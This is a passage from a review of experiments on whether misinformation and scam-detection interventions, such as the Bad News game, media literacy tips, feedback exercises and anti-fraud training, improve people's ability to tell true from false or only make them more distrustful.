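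All four teams found that the game lowered belief in both false and true tweets. Overall, players' ratings fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones. The two falls were about the same size in three of the versions. Only the fourth showed a significantly larger fall for false tweets (0.64 against 0.36), and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04). A signal detection analysis of all four versions together showed that players applied a stricter standard for believing tweets, with no change in their ability to tell true from false. The data on that ability were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on it than if it had one.

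Graham and colleagues point out that even if the game had reduced belief in false tweets by the observed amount and left belief in true tweets unchanged, their comparison of the two would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference. Their failure to find a difference is therefore weak evidence by itself. The fall in belief in true tweets is much firmer evidence, because it was significant in every version.

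The players lost more confidence in tweets they had first rated as true than in those they had been unsure about and rated in the middle of the scale. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that a high rating has further to fall, and high ratings tend to drop a little anyway when people rate the same item again.

Three-quarters of the tweets were false, which may have contributed. Participants leaned towards disbelief before playing, and even the Tetris players became slightly stricter the second time. Graham and colleagues mention a study by Maertens and colleagues (2021) in which the game *raised* ratings of true items when half the items were true, but not when most were false. If the game makes people more alert to a high share of fakes, experiments with mostly false items overstate how much distrust it would cause in ordinary use.

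### A second look at the Indian result

By contrast, Iyengar and colleagues (2023) had found that players became clearly better at telling true headlines from fake ones. They tested about a thousand adults recruited through Indian universities. But all the participants rated one set of headlines before the game and another set after it. If the second set was easier, players would have seemed to improve without learning anything.

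In a study published in December 2025, Seabrooke and colleagues used the same headlines with 150 people of Indian nationality, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About half saw the two sets in reverse order. Discrimination barely changed, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. The response criterion did not change significantly either. Bayesian tests favoured no change by about ten to one for discrimination and five to one for the criterion.

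This experiment found neither the hoped-for benefit nor general distrust. Judgements became somewhat stricter after the game among the 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order, but not among the 76 who saw them in reverse order. The particular headlines used may therefore explain some of the distrust and some of the improvement in earlier studies.

With 150 participants, Seabrooke and colleagues could expect to detect a change of 0.3 standard deviations, but not much less. The reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham estimated the shift towards strictness in the original Indian data at 0.15, which a sample of 150 would miss more often than not. Each test also contained only two true headlines, and everyone in the experiment played the game, so tiredness or practice could have hidden or imitated an effect. The experiment removes most of the reason to think that Indian players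 got better at telling true headlines from false ones, but it is too small to show that the game doesn't affect trust in true news.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest why the game might not improve discrimination. It concentrates on misinformation and gives players little practice with real news, although telling the two apart requires knowing both. The techniques it covers also appear in honest journalism. One study they cite found highly polarised coverage in reputable newspapers, so a reader who treats polarising language as a sign of fakery will reject some accurate reports.

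### Practice with feedback

An obvious remedy is to have people judge real and fake headlines and tell them when they are wrong. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments that tested this. Roozenbeek and van der Linden, who developed the game, were co-authors, so they were testing a fix for their own game.

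In the first experiment, 191 people played Bad News and then rated a dozen new headlines. A random half learned after each headline whether it was real and which technique it used, if any. A week later, everyone rated again the headlines they had rated before the game. Players without feedback rated misinformation slightly lower than before (by 0.14 standard deviations) and real news about the same. Players with feedback lowered their ratings of misinformation by 0.56 standard deviations more than players without it, and raised their ratings of real news by 1.03 more.

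Part of this large gain may come from the feedback, which marked ratings as correct only near the ends of the scale (1 or 2 for misinformation, 6 or 7 for real news). This teaches people to give extreme ratings, which pushes the averages for true and false items apart even if discrimination stays the same. The second experiment, which 312 British participants completed, helps to separate this effect from better discrimination. One group learned only whether each rating fell on the right side of the midpoint. A week later, this group still did better than players without feedback, by 0.35 standard deviations on misinformation and 0.47 on real news. Another group, whose feedback showed the most extreme rating as the right answer, gained about 0.7 on both. Almost half of that group's respondents gave misinformation the lowest possible rating. Leder and colleagues doubt the value of this version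 because it rewards black-and-white thinking.

They then added feedback to two games already in public use, Bad News and the similar Harmony Square, in which the player tries to wreck the peace of a small community during an election. Players rated headlines from 1 to 7 before and after playing.

| Game | Feedback | Change for misinformation | Change for real news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmony Square | no | −0.38 | −0.36 |
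| Harmony Square | yes | −0.19 | +0.77 |
| Bad News | no | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Bad News | yes | −0.26 | +0.20 |
| Bad News, standardised headlines | yes | −0.18 | +0.19 |
| Bad News, the Harmony Square headlines | yes | −0.16 | +0.36 |

Without feedback, Harmony Square players became equally suspicious of real and fake news, as Graham's students had. With feedback, trust in real news rose, but ratings of misinformation fell by less than they had without it. The feedback seems to have made players more accepting in general as well as more discerning. This is unsurprising, because Harmony Square players who called a real headline misleading received a warning against being too sceptical. In the signal detection analysis, discrimination improved significantly in three of the four experiments with feedback. The gain was moderate in Harmony Square, at 0.39 standard deviations, and between 0.06 and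 0.19 in Bad News.

The comparisons within the live games were not randomised. Leder and colleagues collected data with feedback in some weeks and without it in others, and different people may have played in those weeks. The first two experiments were randomised, but all their participants played Bad News, so these experiments cannot show whether the game contributed to the effect of the feedback.

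Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*, tested feedback without the game. They randomly assigned 282 people to four groups. The first judged 42 headlines as true or false and learned the answer after each. The second did the same practice with a story and badges added. The third played Bad News, and the fourth received no training. Everyone then rated 36 new headlines, half of them true.

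No group was meaningfully better than the untrained group at telling true headlines from fake ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.81 for practice with badges and 0.79 for each of the other groups, and the data favoured "no difference" by almost 40 to one. The training also did not significantly change average ratings of true or fake headlines. Bad News therefore did not produce general distrust in this experiment, although groups of about 70 are too small to rule out a modest effect.

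The choice of headlines is one likely reason that feedback worked for Leder and colleagues but not for Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues. Leder and colleagues took theirs from earlier tests of Bad News, and their fake items illustrated the game's techniques, such as the claim that a few rich bankers manipulate the price of Bitcoin. People who get feedback on nine such items may learn what this kind of test item looks like. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues collected true and fake headlines from the internet without regard to technique, which makes the task more realistic and leaves less of a pattern to learn. The same difference may explain why Bad News lowered trust in Canada but not in this study. A true tweet written to resemble the others in a Bad News test is easier to mistake for manipulation than an ordinary headline is.

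The practice may also have been too short. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues note that successful training of this kind, for example on unfamiliar shapes, usually uses more examples and repeats them. Seabrooke and colleagues report that in another study, practice with examples markedly improved people's ability to tell real images from AI-generated ones. But in the headline experiment, the untrained group was already good at judging headlines, so there was less to teach. Pfänder and Altay conclude from their pooled data that most people already have the skill to spot the false news that researchers usually test, and that it may be more useful to motivate them to use it.

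### Tips against fake news and tips for reliable news

Literacy tips take a minute to read, and far more people will see them than will finish a fifteen-minute game. Guess and colleagues (2020) tested an early model, Facebook's advice on spotting false news, in the United States and India. The tips lowered belief in both mainstream and false headlines, but more so for false ones. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* (2024) cites later research finding that such tips improve judgements of political news in several countries, with gains that last for weeks. In its own trial, the tips made American adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate news about cancer.

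Tips about fake news could make people distrust genuine news by making them more suspicious. According to *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* (2022), people normally assume that what others tell them is true, and when experimenters make them suspicious of a speaker, they catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths. This explanation fits news less well than conversation, because most participants in news experiments start out slightly too sceptical.

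Newer trials show that added suspicion is not inevitable. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* (2024) describes a Hungarian intervention that appealed to participants as people who could help their relatives with misinformation. Four weeks later, about 550 people rated political news. The intervention group rated fake news 0.27 standard deviations lower than the control group did, and rated real news the same. The evidence for better discernment is less certain than this suggests. The difference in effect between fake and real news was statistically significant, but a Bayesian analysis favoured no improvement by about four to one, and the gain was clear only for pro-government news. In Slovakia, *Brief and Effective* (Lorko, Čavojová and Šrol, 2026) tested tips on a representative sample of adults and found better discernment of fake news about COVID-19 and Russia's war in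 Ukraine.

Perhaps the tips could be less one-sided. In *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust*, Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) tested three kinds of tips on 3,919 Americans. One kind encouraged scepticism of false news, another encouraged trust in true news, and the third did both. All three improved discernment in what people believed and in what they were willing to share. The sceptical tips reduced belief in false news and sharing of it. The trusting tips increased belief in true news, sharing of it, and trust in traditional media.

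Altay and colleagues also varied how much of the news was true, which few experiments do. The purely sceptical and purely trusting tips worked best when half the news was true, and the mixed tips worked best when 75% was. That was the most realistic proportion they tested, but it is still far below the 94% or more that most estimates give for people's online news. If encouragement to trust is more valuable when more of the news is true, the best tips for everyday reading might lean further towards trust than any of the mixed tips in the experiment.

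Telling people that most news is honest seems to do less. *Striking the balance between fake and real* compared ordinary warnings about misinformation with messages that put the threat in proportion. One of these messages told readers that most regular news can be trusted and that only a very small share of information is fake or misleading. Neither kind of message improved discernment overall. Some readers became less willing to believe accurate information, and the effects depended on how much they had trusted the media beforehand. Hoes and colleagues softened news coverage in the same way, but it raised scepticism about as much as the unsoftened version. They suspect that people needed a number because "not widespread" is vague. It may also be that reassurance, unlike a tip, gives readers no way to judge the next headline.

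### Ratings made minutes later

Leder and colleagues see little reason to worry if a true headline's rating drops by half a point on a seven-point scale. They argue that a reader who moves from 6.5 to 6 still believes the headline, and that nobody has shown that a humorous game makes people abandon established facts. They also cite British research that found lower COVID-19 vaccination rates in regions where people believed more fake news, but no such link with belief in real news. Finally, a side effect that a short exercise can reverse is unlikely to be deep.

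The first point is right about headlines that people are sure of. But two-thirds of the true tweets in the Canadian experiments started near the middle of the scale, where half a point can separate mild belief from mild disbelief. Much real news also falls near the middle for someone reading it for the first time. The last point is a good reason to add feedback to a game, but it does not help anyone who played without feedback.

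Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues answer the general argument with a comparison to cancer diagnosis. If training helped oncologists find more tumours but also led them to see tumours in healthy patients, nobody would judge it by the first result alone. Wrongly doubting a headline is much less serious than unnecessary surgery. They concede that the games make true news seem less reliable, though not unreliable, and that nobody has measured the consequences. More doubt might lead people to check more facts.

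These experiments cannot settle that, because of the tasks they use. In most of them, participants take part for money or course credit. They read tips or play a game about fake news, and a few minutes later rate a handful of headlines that a researcher has picked. Where participants were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to conclude that the intervention changed the ratings. But participants can easily guess what the researcher is looking for, lose nothing by doubting a true item, and cannot look it up or ask someone. Players of the live games were not paid, but they had chosen to play a game about misinformation, which makes them unusual in another way.

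The few delayed tests suggest that the distrust fades. In the American survey it was gone after a week, and Bad News players who received no feedback rated real news no lower a week later than before they played. Graham and colleagues doubt that their players would have been more sceptical of posts they saw the next day. They raised this doubt about the game's benefits, but it also applies to the game's harm.

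## Pooled reanalyses of inoculation studies

Many inoculation experiments have about a hundred players and two or three true headlines, too few to show whether players became more discerning or only more suspicious. Three teams have therefore pooled experiments and reanalysed them with signal detection theory. Two concluded that inoculation makes people more suspicious of news in general without making them better at telling true news from false. The third, which includes Sander van der Linden, a co-developer of Bad News, concluded that inoculation does improve people's ability to tell the two apart, without making them more suspicious.

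### Five studies and their ROC curves

In March 2022 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham searched for studies of games designed to counter fake news that had collected ratings of both true and false items and whose data they could obtain. Five of 41 candidates qualified, one on Go Viral! and four on Bad News. All five were by proponents of inoculation, who had concluded that the games help people spot misinformation. Basol and colleagues (2020) and Maertens and colleagues (2021) based that conclusion on false items alone.

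Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measured discrimination by the area under the ROC curve. For response bias they used an index that does not assume bell curves:

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

H is the share of true items a person accepts, and F is the share of false items they accept. The index runs from −1 for someone who accepts everything to 1 for someone who rejects everything. A person who accepts 70% of true items and 30% of false ones scores 0. If training makes that person stricter and the shares fall to 59% and 20%, the score rises to nearly 0.5. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated the index at each of the six cut-offs on the seven-point scale and averaged the results.

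In the largest study, by Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), 13,564 players rated the same five items before and after playing the game Bad News. Discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations, and strictness rose by 0.40. Players accepted fewer false items and about as many true ones, so a rise in strictness does not by itself mean that people reject more true news.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute the game's apparent success to the choice of headlines. The two true items were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players rated them 6.10 out of 7 on average before the game, which was unlikely to make anyone doubt them. The false items were inventions that nobody could have heard of, such as a pay dispute delaying the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*. A player who grew suspicious of everything unfamiliar would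 have lowered their ratings of only the false items, and would have seemed more discerning.

The other Bad News studies used more obscure true items, such as the Super Bowl getting its lowest television ratings in ten years. In Basol and colleagues' experiment, participants gave true items the top rating about 10% of the time, compared with 60% in the 2019 study. Bad News players became 0.47 standard deviations stricter but no better at telling true items from false ones, while Tetris players did not change significantly on either measure.

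Maertens and colleagues followed their players for up to 13 weeks and likewise found that they became stricter but no better at telling real news from fake. In the study's supplement, Maertens (2020) reported that players' average rating of real news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 in the first experiment, while the control group's barely changed. According to a footnote, this measure is unreliable because it covers so few items, and a related study found that the game raised ratings of real news. The strictness lasted 13 weeks in the experiment that tested players repeatedly, but had faded by the ninth week in another that retested them only once after the first day. Repeated testing may therefore make the strictness last longer.

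For all five studies together, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compared the changes among players with the changes in the control groups, in standard deviations:

| | Players | Control groups | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (p = 0.61) |
| Greater strictness | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (p = 0.01) |

The estimate in the first row does not show that the games improved discrimination, but it is too imprecise to rule that out. Its test statistic implies a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so the games could have improved discrimination by almost 0.4 or made it worse by 0.2.

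The second row probably overstates the shift. Three of the eight effects for players come from analyses of several tests at once, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham converted to the same scale. The conversion gives larger numbers for similar changes. The strictness index rose by 0.17 in the experiment by Basol and colleagues, which counts as 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.15 in the second experiment by Maertens and colleagues, which counts as 0.87. A rough calculation, using a plain average without any of the converted figures, gives a rise in strictness of about 0.32 for players and 0.09 for the control groups, and a gain in discrimination of 0.11 for players and none for the control groups. On these figures the games still increase strictness more than discrimination, but the difference is smaller than in the published results.

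### Fourteen experiments with Bad News

Seabrooke and colleagues later listed 14 Bad News experiments that researchers had analysed with ROC curves. The list leaves out Go Viral! and adds newer work, including two experiments by Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) and a Swedish study of pupils aged 16 to 19 by Axelsson and colleagues (2024). The table gives the change among players in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change, and a positive number in the last column means players became stricter.

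| Experiment | Participants | Discrimination | Strictness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019 | about 14,000 | 0.17* | 0.40* |
| Basol, 2020 | 198 | 0.09 | 0.47* |
| Maertens, 2021, first | 118 | 0.12 | 1.40* |
| Maertens, 2021, second | 110 | 0.20 | 0.87* |
| Roozenbeek, 2021, headline set A | 480 in both sets | 0.16 | 0.39* |
| Same experiment, headline set B | | 0.07 | 0.07 |
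| Roozenbeek, 2022, first | 1,216 | 0.02 | 0.37* |
| Roozenbeek, 2022, second, set A | 968 in both sets | 0.13* | 0.19* |
| Same experiment, set B | | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Graham, 2023 | 353 | no change | stricter* |
| Iyengar, 2023 | 1,002 | 0.45* | 0.15* |
| Modirrousta-Galian, 2023 | 282 | no change | not given |
| Axelsson, 2024 | 516 | 0.06* | not given |
| Leder, 2024, fourth, game only | 2,558 in both versions | −0.05 | 0.35* |
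| Same experiment, game with feedback | | 0.06* | 0.16* |
| Leder, 2024, fifth, with feedback | 419 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Leder, 2024, sixth, with feedback | 882 | 0.19* | −0.10* |

Ten of these experiments measured strictness in people who played without feedback. Players became significantly stricter in all ten, although in two experiments they did so with only one of the two headline sets. Discrimination improved significantly in three. One was the 2019 study, which used famous true headlines. Another was the Indian study by Iyengar and colleagues, but its gain disappeared when Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with the headlines in both orders. The third gain was small, barely significant and limited to one headline set.

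Even so, most of the estimates for discrimination are slightly above zero. Effects of 0.05 to 0.15 are too small for an experiment with a hundred players to detect, but pooling enough experiments could make them statistically significant. Most of the experiments lacked a control group that did not play, so some of the change in either column could come from rating headlines twice.

### Thirty-three experiments and the opposite conclusion

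Simchon and colleagues (online October 2025, in print February 2026) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, covering inoculation videos as well as games. Their hierarchical Bayesian model estimates each experiment's effect together with the average across experiments. It pulls estimates from small, noisy experiments towards that average more strongly than those from large ones. They found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical overall.

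Simchon and colleagues also concluded that platforms can use inoculation widely "without concerns about breeding generalized distrust", as quoted in Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*. Stafford, who writes a newsletter on the psychology of persuasion and reasoning, praises their preregistration, open data and open code. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham did not preregister their reanalysis, and they developed their explanation of the 2019 result after seeing it.

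Stafford's one reservation is that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically clear signs of manipulation, adding more of them cannot remove it. Stafford contrasts them with an independent study by Hoes and colleagues, but that study did not test inoculation. The Canadian experiments by Graham and colleagues are a better independent check because they tested Bad News. They found that it made participants stricter but no better at telling true from false.

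### A comparison of seven interventions

A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, covers 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and extends well beyond inoculation. It is a network meta-analysis, which can compare two interventions that have never been tested against each other if both have been tested against the same alternative, such as no training. The team calculated d′ and c for each participant from that person's answers.

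The main analysis uses 19,260 of the participants. The table, from the preprint's supplement, shows how each intervention changed d′ and c compared with no intervention, and the range that has a 95% probability of containing each effect.

| Intervention | Participants | Change in d′ | Change in c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.21) |
| Media literacy training | 5,015 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
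| Writing letters to older people | 1,458 | 0.05 (−0.09 to 0.20) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) |
| Financial incentives | 1,246 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |
| Reminders to consider accuracy | 1,150 | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |
| Awareness of one's own biases | 377 | 0.02 (−0.18 to 0.21) | 0.04 (−0.25 to 0.32) |
| Feedback | 57 | 0.15 (−0.21 to 0.51) | 0.21 (−0.09 to 0.53) |

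Only 729 people, fewer than 4% of those in the main analysis, received inoculation. The range for their strictness only just excludes zero, and the range for discrimination includes a gain of the size found in most of the Bad News experiments. An extended analysis, which adds ratings from before the interventions and from later follow-ups, includes 2,711 people who received inoculation and another 1,466 who received inoculation plus feedback. Even these groups are a small part of the 30,530 participants, so the total is a poor guide to how well the preprint tests inoculation.

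The evidence on media literacy is much stronger, with about seven times as many participants. Literacy training made people stricter and may also have made them slightly more discerning. According to the preprint's abstract, the training did not improve discrimination, but the range for that effect runs from just below zero to 0.16, so a small benefit is more likely than none.

These shifts in c are modest. If someone accepts 70% of true items and 30% of false ones, a rise of 0.10 in c would lower those rates to about 66% and 27%. Among 1,000 items of which 5% are false, that person would reject about 34 more true items and fewer than two more false ones.

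Financial incentives were the only intervention that clearly improved discrimination, and they did not make people stricter. Paying people does not teach them how to recognise a fake, so any improvement must come from skill they already had but were not using. This fits Pfänder and Altay's suggestion that motivation may matter more than training. Incentives are hard to offer outside an experiment because whoever pays has to know the right answers.

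The abstract also reports that discrimination improved three to four weeks after the interventions. In the supplement, however, this improvement is a difference between testing times that applies to the control groups as well, so the interventions may not have caused it. Relative to the control groups, inoculated participants' discrimination was worse four weeks after the intervention than straight after it, by 0.22 in d′.

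### Reviews that leave true news out

Larger reviews are less informative about general distrust. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2023) combines 42 studies with 42,530 participants, most of them in the United States. Thirty-one of the studies reported how credible people found misinformation, but only 26 reported how credible they found real information, which is needed to tell whether they believed genuine information less. Only 12 reported how well people told the two apart when judging credibility, and 35 of the 42 measured the effects immediately after the inoculation.

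*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* has twice as many participants but is even less useful here. It pools 40 studies from 2020 to 2024 with 85,373 people, but its two main outcomes cover only misleading content, namely how credible people find it and how likely they say they are to share it.

### Why the results differ

The teams disagree less about discrimination than their conclusions suggest. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham could not exclude a moderate benefit, and many of the individual estimates are slightly positive. Simchon and colleagues had four times as many experiments, so they may have confirmed a gain that the earlier data were too limited to establish. The disagreement about strictness is harder to explain, because players became stricter in all ten experiments that measured strictness without feedback.

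Both of these reanalyses used studies by the proponents of inoculation, so the choice of research group cannot explain why they differ. That choice could help explain why Simchon and colleagues disagree with Graham and colleagues. As with the feedback exercises, players may have learned to recognise false headlines written using the game's techniques, a skill that might not carry over to other false news.

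Differences between headlines have clearer effects. In Roozenbeek and colleagues' 2020 experiment (2021 in print), the headlines in set A were harder to judge than those in set B. Before the game, players rated set A's true items 4.50 and its false ones 2.73, compared with 5.08 and 2.60 in set B. After the game, they became stricter about set A but not about set B. The second of the group's 2022 experiments showed the same contrast. People seem to keep their opinion of headlines they are fairly sure about and become more suspicious of the rest.

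Ease is not the whole explanation, though. The true headlines in the first experiment by Maertens and colleagues had an average rating of 5.71 before the game, higher than those in set B, and players still rated them lower afterwards. Remembering an event from the news, as with Brexit, may protect a headline's rating better than plausibility alone. Outside the laboratory, most news is new to the person reading it, so tests with famous true headlines will make inoculation look safer than it is. Such headlines could explain some of the improved discrimination that Simchon and colleagues found, but they don't easily explain the lack of a shift in strictness, since strictness rose even in the 2019 study, which used two famous headlines.

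The Go Viral! study asked whether an item was manipulative instead of whether it was reliable. The choice of question seems to make little difference to the pattern, since players of both games became stricter. But it changes what the results mean, because a true headline can be manipulative.

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught people 13 groups of persuasion strategies, drawn from 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and tried to prevent them from confusing persuasion with falsehood. They randomly assigned 749 American adults to five conditions. Some learned the strategies and practised on three claims with feedback, and some of these also read a reminder that a persuasive technique does not make a claim false. Everyone then rated seven true and 13 false claims.

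Average belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 to 5.09 out of 7. Even people who learned the strategies without the reminder did not become more cynical. Learning about manipulation therefore does not have to cause general distrust. The benefit was less certain, because the gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider with the reminder than with no briefing, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was 0.42 points wider for claims people found unfamiliar and almost unchanged for familiar ones.

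Two older AI models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, rated the same kinds of claims, and the reminder mattered more for Gemini. Gemini rated true claims 5.26 without a briefing and 4.82 after a briefing on the strategies alone, with no similar drop for false claims. Adding the reminder raised its ratings of true claims and lowered its ratings of false ones. GPT-4o-mini became better at telling true claims from false ones even without the reminder.

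The datasets also differ in format. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed only games, while Simchon and colleagues included videos too, such as the five short videos about manipulation techniques in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022). But Simchon and colleagues report better discrimination and no added bias for both games and videos, so the videos alone cannot explain the disagreement.

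Other forms of inoculation need not cause distrust either. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* checked whether inoculation made people more suspicious in general, because of the earlier findings about games. An inoculation that focused on accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false claims in favour of delaying climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations. Their judgements of true claims, whether for or against delay, stayed about the same.

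The handling of rating scales affects the network meta-analysis most. Its researchers reduced every scale to yes or no, treated midpoint answers as missing, and excluded participants with missing values, losing 28% of participants in all. A yes-or-no analysis records no change when someone lowers their rating of a false headline from 3 to 1 on a seven-point scale, even though they have become much surer that it is false. It also misses a drop from 7 to 5 for a true headline. Excluding people who chose the midpoint removes many of those who were unsure, and they may be the people whom inoculation affects most.

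The team checked its results with a further analysis restricted to scales without a midpoint. This analysis includes no inoculation participants, so it cannot show whether the procedure distorted the result for inoculation. However, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham kept the full scales and also found greater strictness, so the yes-or-no scoring cannot be the main reason for that finding.

Control groups may explain part of the disagreement about strictness. Simchon and colleagues compared inoculated participants with controls, whereas many of the figures for individual Bad News experiments only compare players before and after the game. People who play Tetris or do nothing also become a little stricter when they rate headlines again. But the first reanalysis still found a shift of 0.41 after subtracting the change in the control groups, or roughly half that without the converted figures, and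 Graham and colleagues also found a shift relative to people who played Tetris. None of these explanations fully accounts for the absence of a shift in the larger dataset. To find the reason, someone would need to run both methods on the same experiments and report the results separately for well-known and obscure true headlines.

Pfänder and Altay, who are independent of the teams that disagree, planned a broader analysis of this kind. They registered *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* in December 2024, before analysing the data. Like the network meta-analysis, it reduces rating scales to yes or no, but it drops only the midpoint answers, not the people who gave them. By June 2025, they had results from 13 experiments with about 18,700 participants and still considered it unclear whether such interventions improve discrimination or only increase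 scepticism (Pfänder and Altay, 2025, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*). They do not appear to have published a finished version since. The 13 experiments tested literacy training, warnings, labels and similar measures, but no inoculation games or videos. The finished analysis will need to include experiments on these before it can help to settle this dispute.

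## Experiments on anti-fraud and phishing training

Mistaken distrust is easier to identify in studies of fraud than in studies of news. A message that claims to come from a bank either came from the bank or did not, so rejecting a genuine one is clearly a mistake, whatever its tone. In some trials of anti-fraud training, people learned to catch more scams and also to trust more genuine messages, which players of inoculation games have rarely done. In other trials, people became more suspicious of both scams and genuine messages.

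### Social Security scams

In 2020 Americans made more than 700,000 complaints about scammers posing as the Social Security Administration, the agency that pays public pensions and disability benefits. Robb and Wendel, in *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, tested whether a roughly five-minute lesson could protect people without making them ignore the real agency. They recruited 4,164 people across several experiments, but their main comparison uses 712 who completed both the training and a test some days later.

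One group had interactive training. They judged six messages, three genuine and three fake, learned the answer after each, and saw tips attached to the parts of the message that gave it away. A second group read the tips without any practice, and a third read a warning that the agency already emails to the public. The control group read about internet addiction. The test contained seven fake and five genuine messages, some of them in the name of Amazon or the Red Cross. Robb and Wendel report the average number of mistakes, which gives these rates:

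| Training | Fake messages recognised | Genuine messages accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68% | 67% |
| Written tips | 69% | 65% |
| The agency's existing warning | 66% | 66% |
| Interactive training | 74% | 75% |

Only the interactive group differed significantly from the control group, and it did better on both kinds of message. d′, calculated from these averages, rises from about 0.9 to 1.3, and c stays at zero, as with the invented training Y. The agency's existing warning made no measurable difference to either rate.

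The extra trust was mainly in messages from the agency. Acceptance of a genuine email about replacement Social Security cards rose from 64% to 85%, and acceptance of two other genuine agency messages rose by 12 percentage points each. The test included only two genuine messages from other senders. Nearly everyone already accepted Amazon's delivery notice, and acceptance of a Red Cross text about plasma donation fell from 52% to 46%, a drop that could be due to chance.

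Robb and Wendel conclude that the training also helps with messages from other organisations. Their results support this for fakes, since recognition of a fraudulent Red Cross email rose from 42% to 63%. But their total for other organisations seems to include one of the genuine Social Security emails, because the figures for single messages add up only if it is counted. The study barely tests whether people who learn to trust one real agency become more or less trusting of other genuine senders.

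The training improved participants' judgments of emails but not of text messages. On average, trained participants judged 6.1 of the eight emails correctly, against 5.4 in the control group, but both groups got about 1.4 of the two texts right. Trained participants did slightly better on letters, but that difference could be due to chance. Robb and Wendel find this unsurprising, because the training taught people to open an email's header and hover over its links, and neither is possible with a letter or in most texting apps.

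In a second experiment, 533 people took the test about two weeks after the training, in a working email program instead of a survey page. The trained group recognised 64% of the fakes, compared with 56% in the control group, and accepted 75% of the genuine messages, compared with 71%. Only the first difference was statistically significant, so the gain in trust is less certain than the gain in detection. Neither experiment showed any sign of general distrust.

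DeLiema, Robb and Wendel (2024), in *What does trust have to do with it?*, tested similar training and found that both the interactive version and written tips improved recognition of genuine messages as well as scams. The test had ten emails, websites and letters, half of them fake, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Yes, You Can be Trained to Detect Imposter Scams*. The researchers also examined whether fraud itself destroys trust in the agencies that scammers impersonate. People who had fallen for an imposter scam were no more mistrustful than others. This is reassuring, but it compares different people at one point in time. If trusting people are more likely to be defrauded, victims could lose a good deal of trust and still be no more suspicious than anyone else.

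### Tips in Kenya

The clearest case of fraud training causing general distrust comes from Kenya, where most adults use mobile money and scam texts are common. In *Can you spot a scam?*, Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) showed 1,000 Kenyans two sets of six text messages, each with four scams and two genuine messages from banks or phone companies. All the messages were collected from social media users. Between the sets, a random half of the participants saw the usual tips, which warn about spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links, and requests for PINs or passwords.

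The control group recognised 69% of the scams in the second set and accepted 71% of the genuine messages. The tips raised recognition of scams by eight percentage points and lowered acceptance of genuine messages by nine. Applying those changes to the control group's rates leaves d′ at about 1.05 and raises c from roughly zero to 0.22. The invented training X had almost the same effect. If 5% of messages were scams, the Kenyan tips would stop four more scams in every 1,000 messages and cause people to reject about 86 more genuine ones, or about 21 for each additional scam stopped.

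That calculation probably exaggerates the problem in everyday use, because Kubilay and colleagues deliberately chose messages that their coders had found ambiguous. With the easier messages, tips improved recognition of scams without reducing recognition of genuine ones. On the other hand, Kubilay and colleagues point out that health services, employers and farm programmes in Kenya, as well as banks, rely on texts, and that many people can be reached only by phone.

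Half the participants received a small payment for each correct answer. Payment had helped people tell true news from false in other experiments, but it made no difference here. The tips still lowered paid participants' accuracy on genuine messages by seven points. The tips also made people more confident in their answers overall, and their confidence about genuine messages did not fall even though they misjudged more of them. Trust in digital financial services as a whole did not change.

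Much of the drop in acceptance of genuine messages came from those that looked like scams. Two of the four official messages contained at least one feature that the tips warned about, and in an exploratory analysis, acceptance fell only for those two. The tips also seem to have made people somewhat more cautious in general, since people became better at recognising the one scam that had none of the listed features, but a single message is weak evidence.

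### A scam game in India

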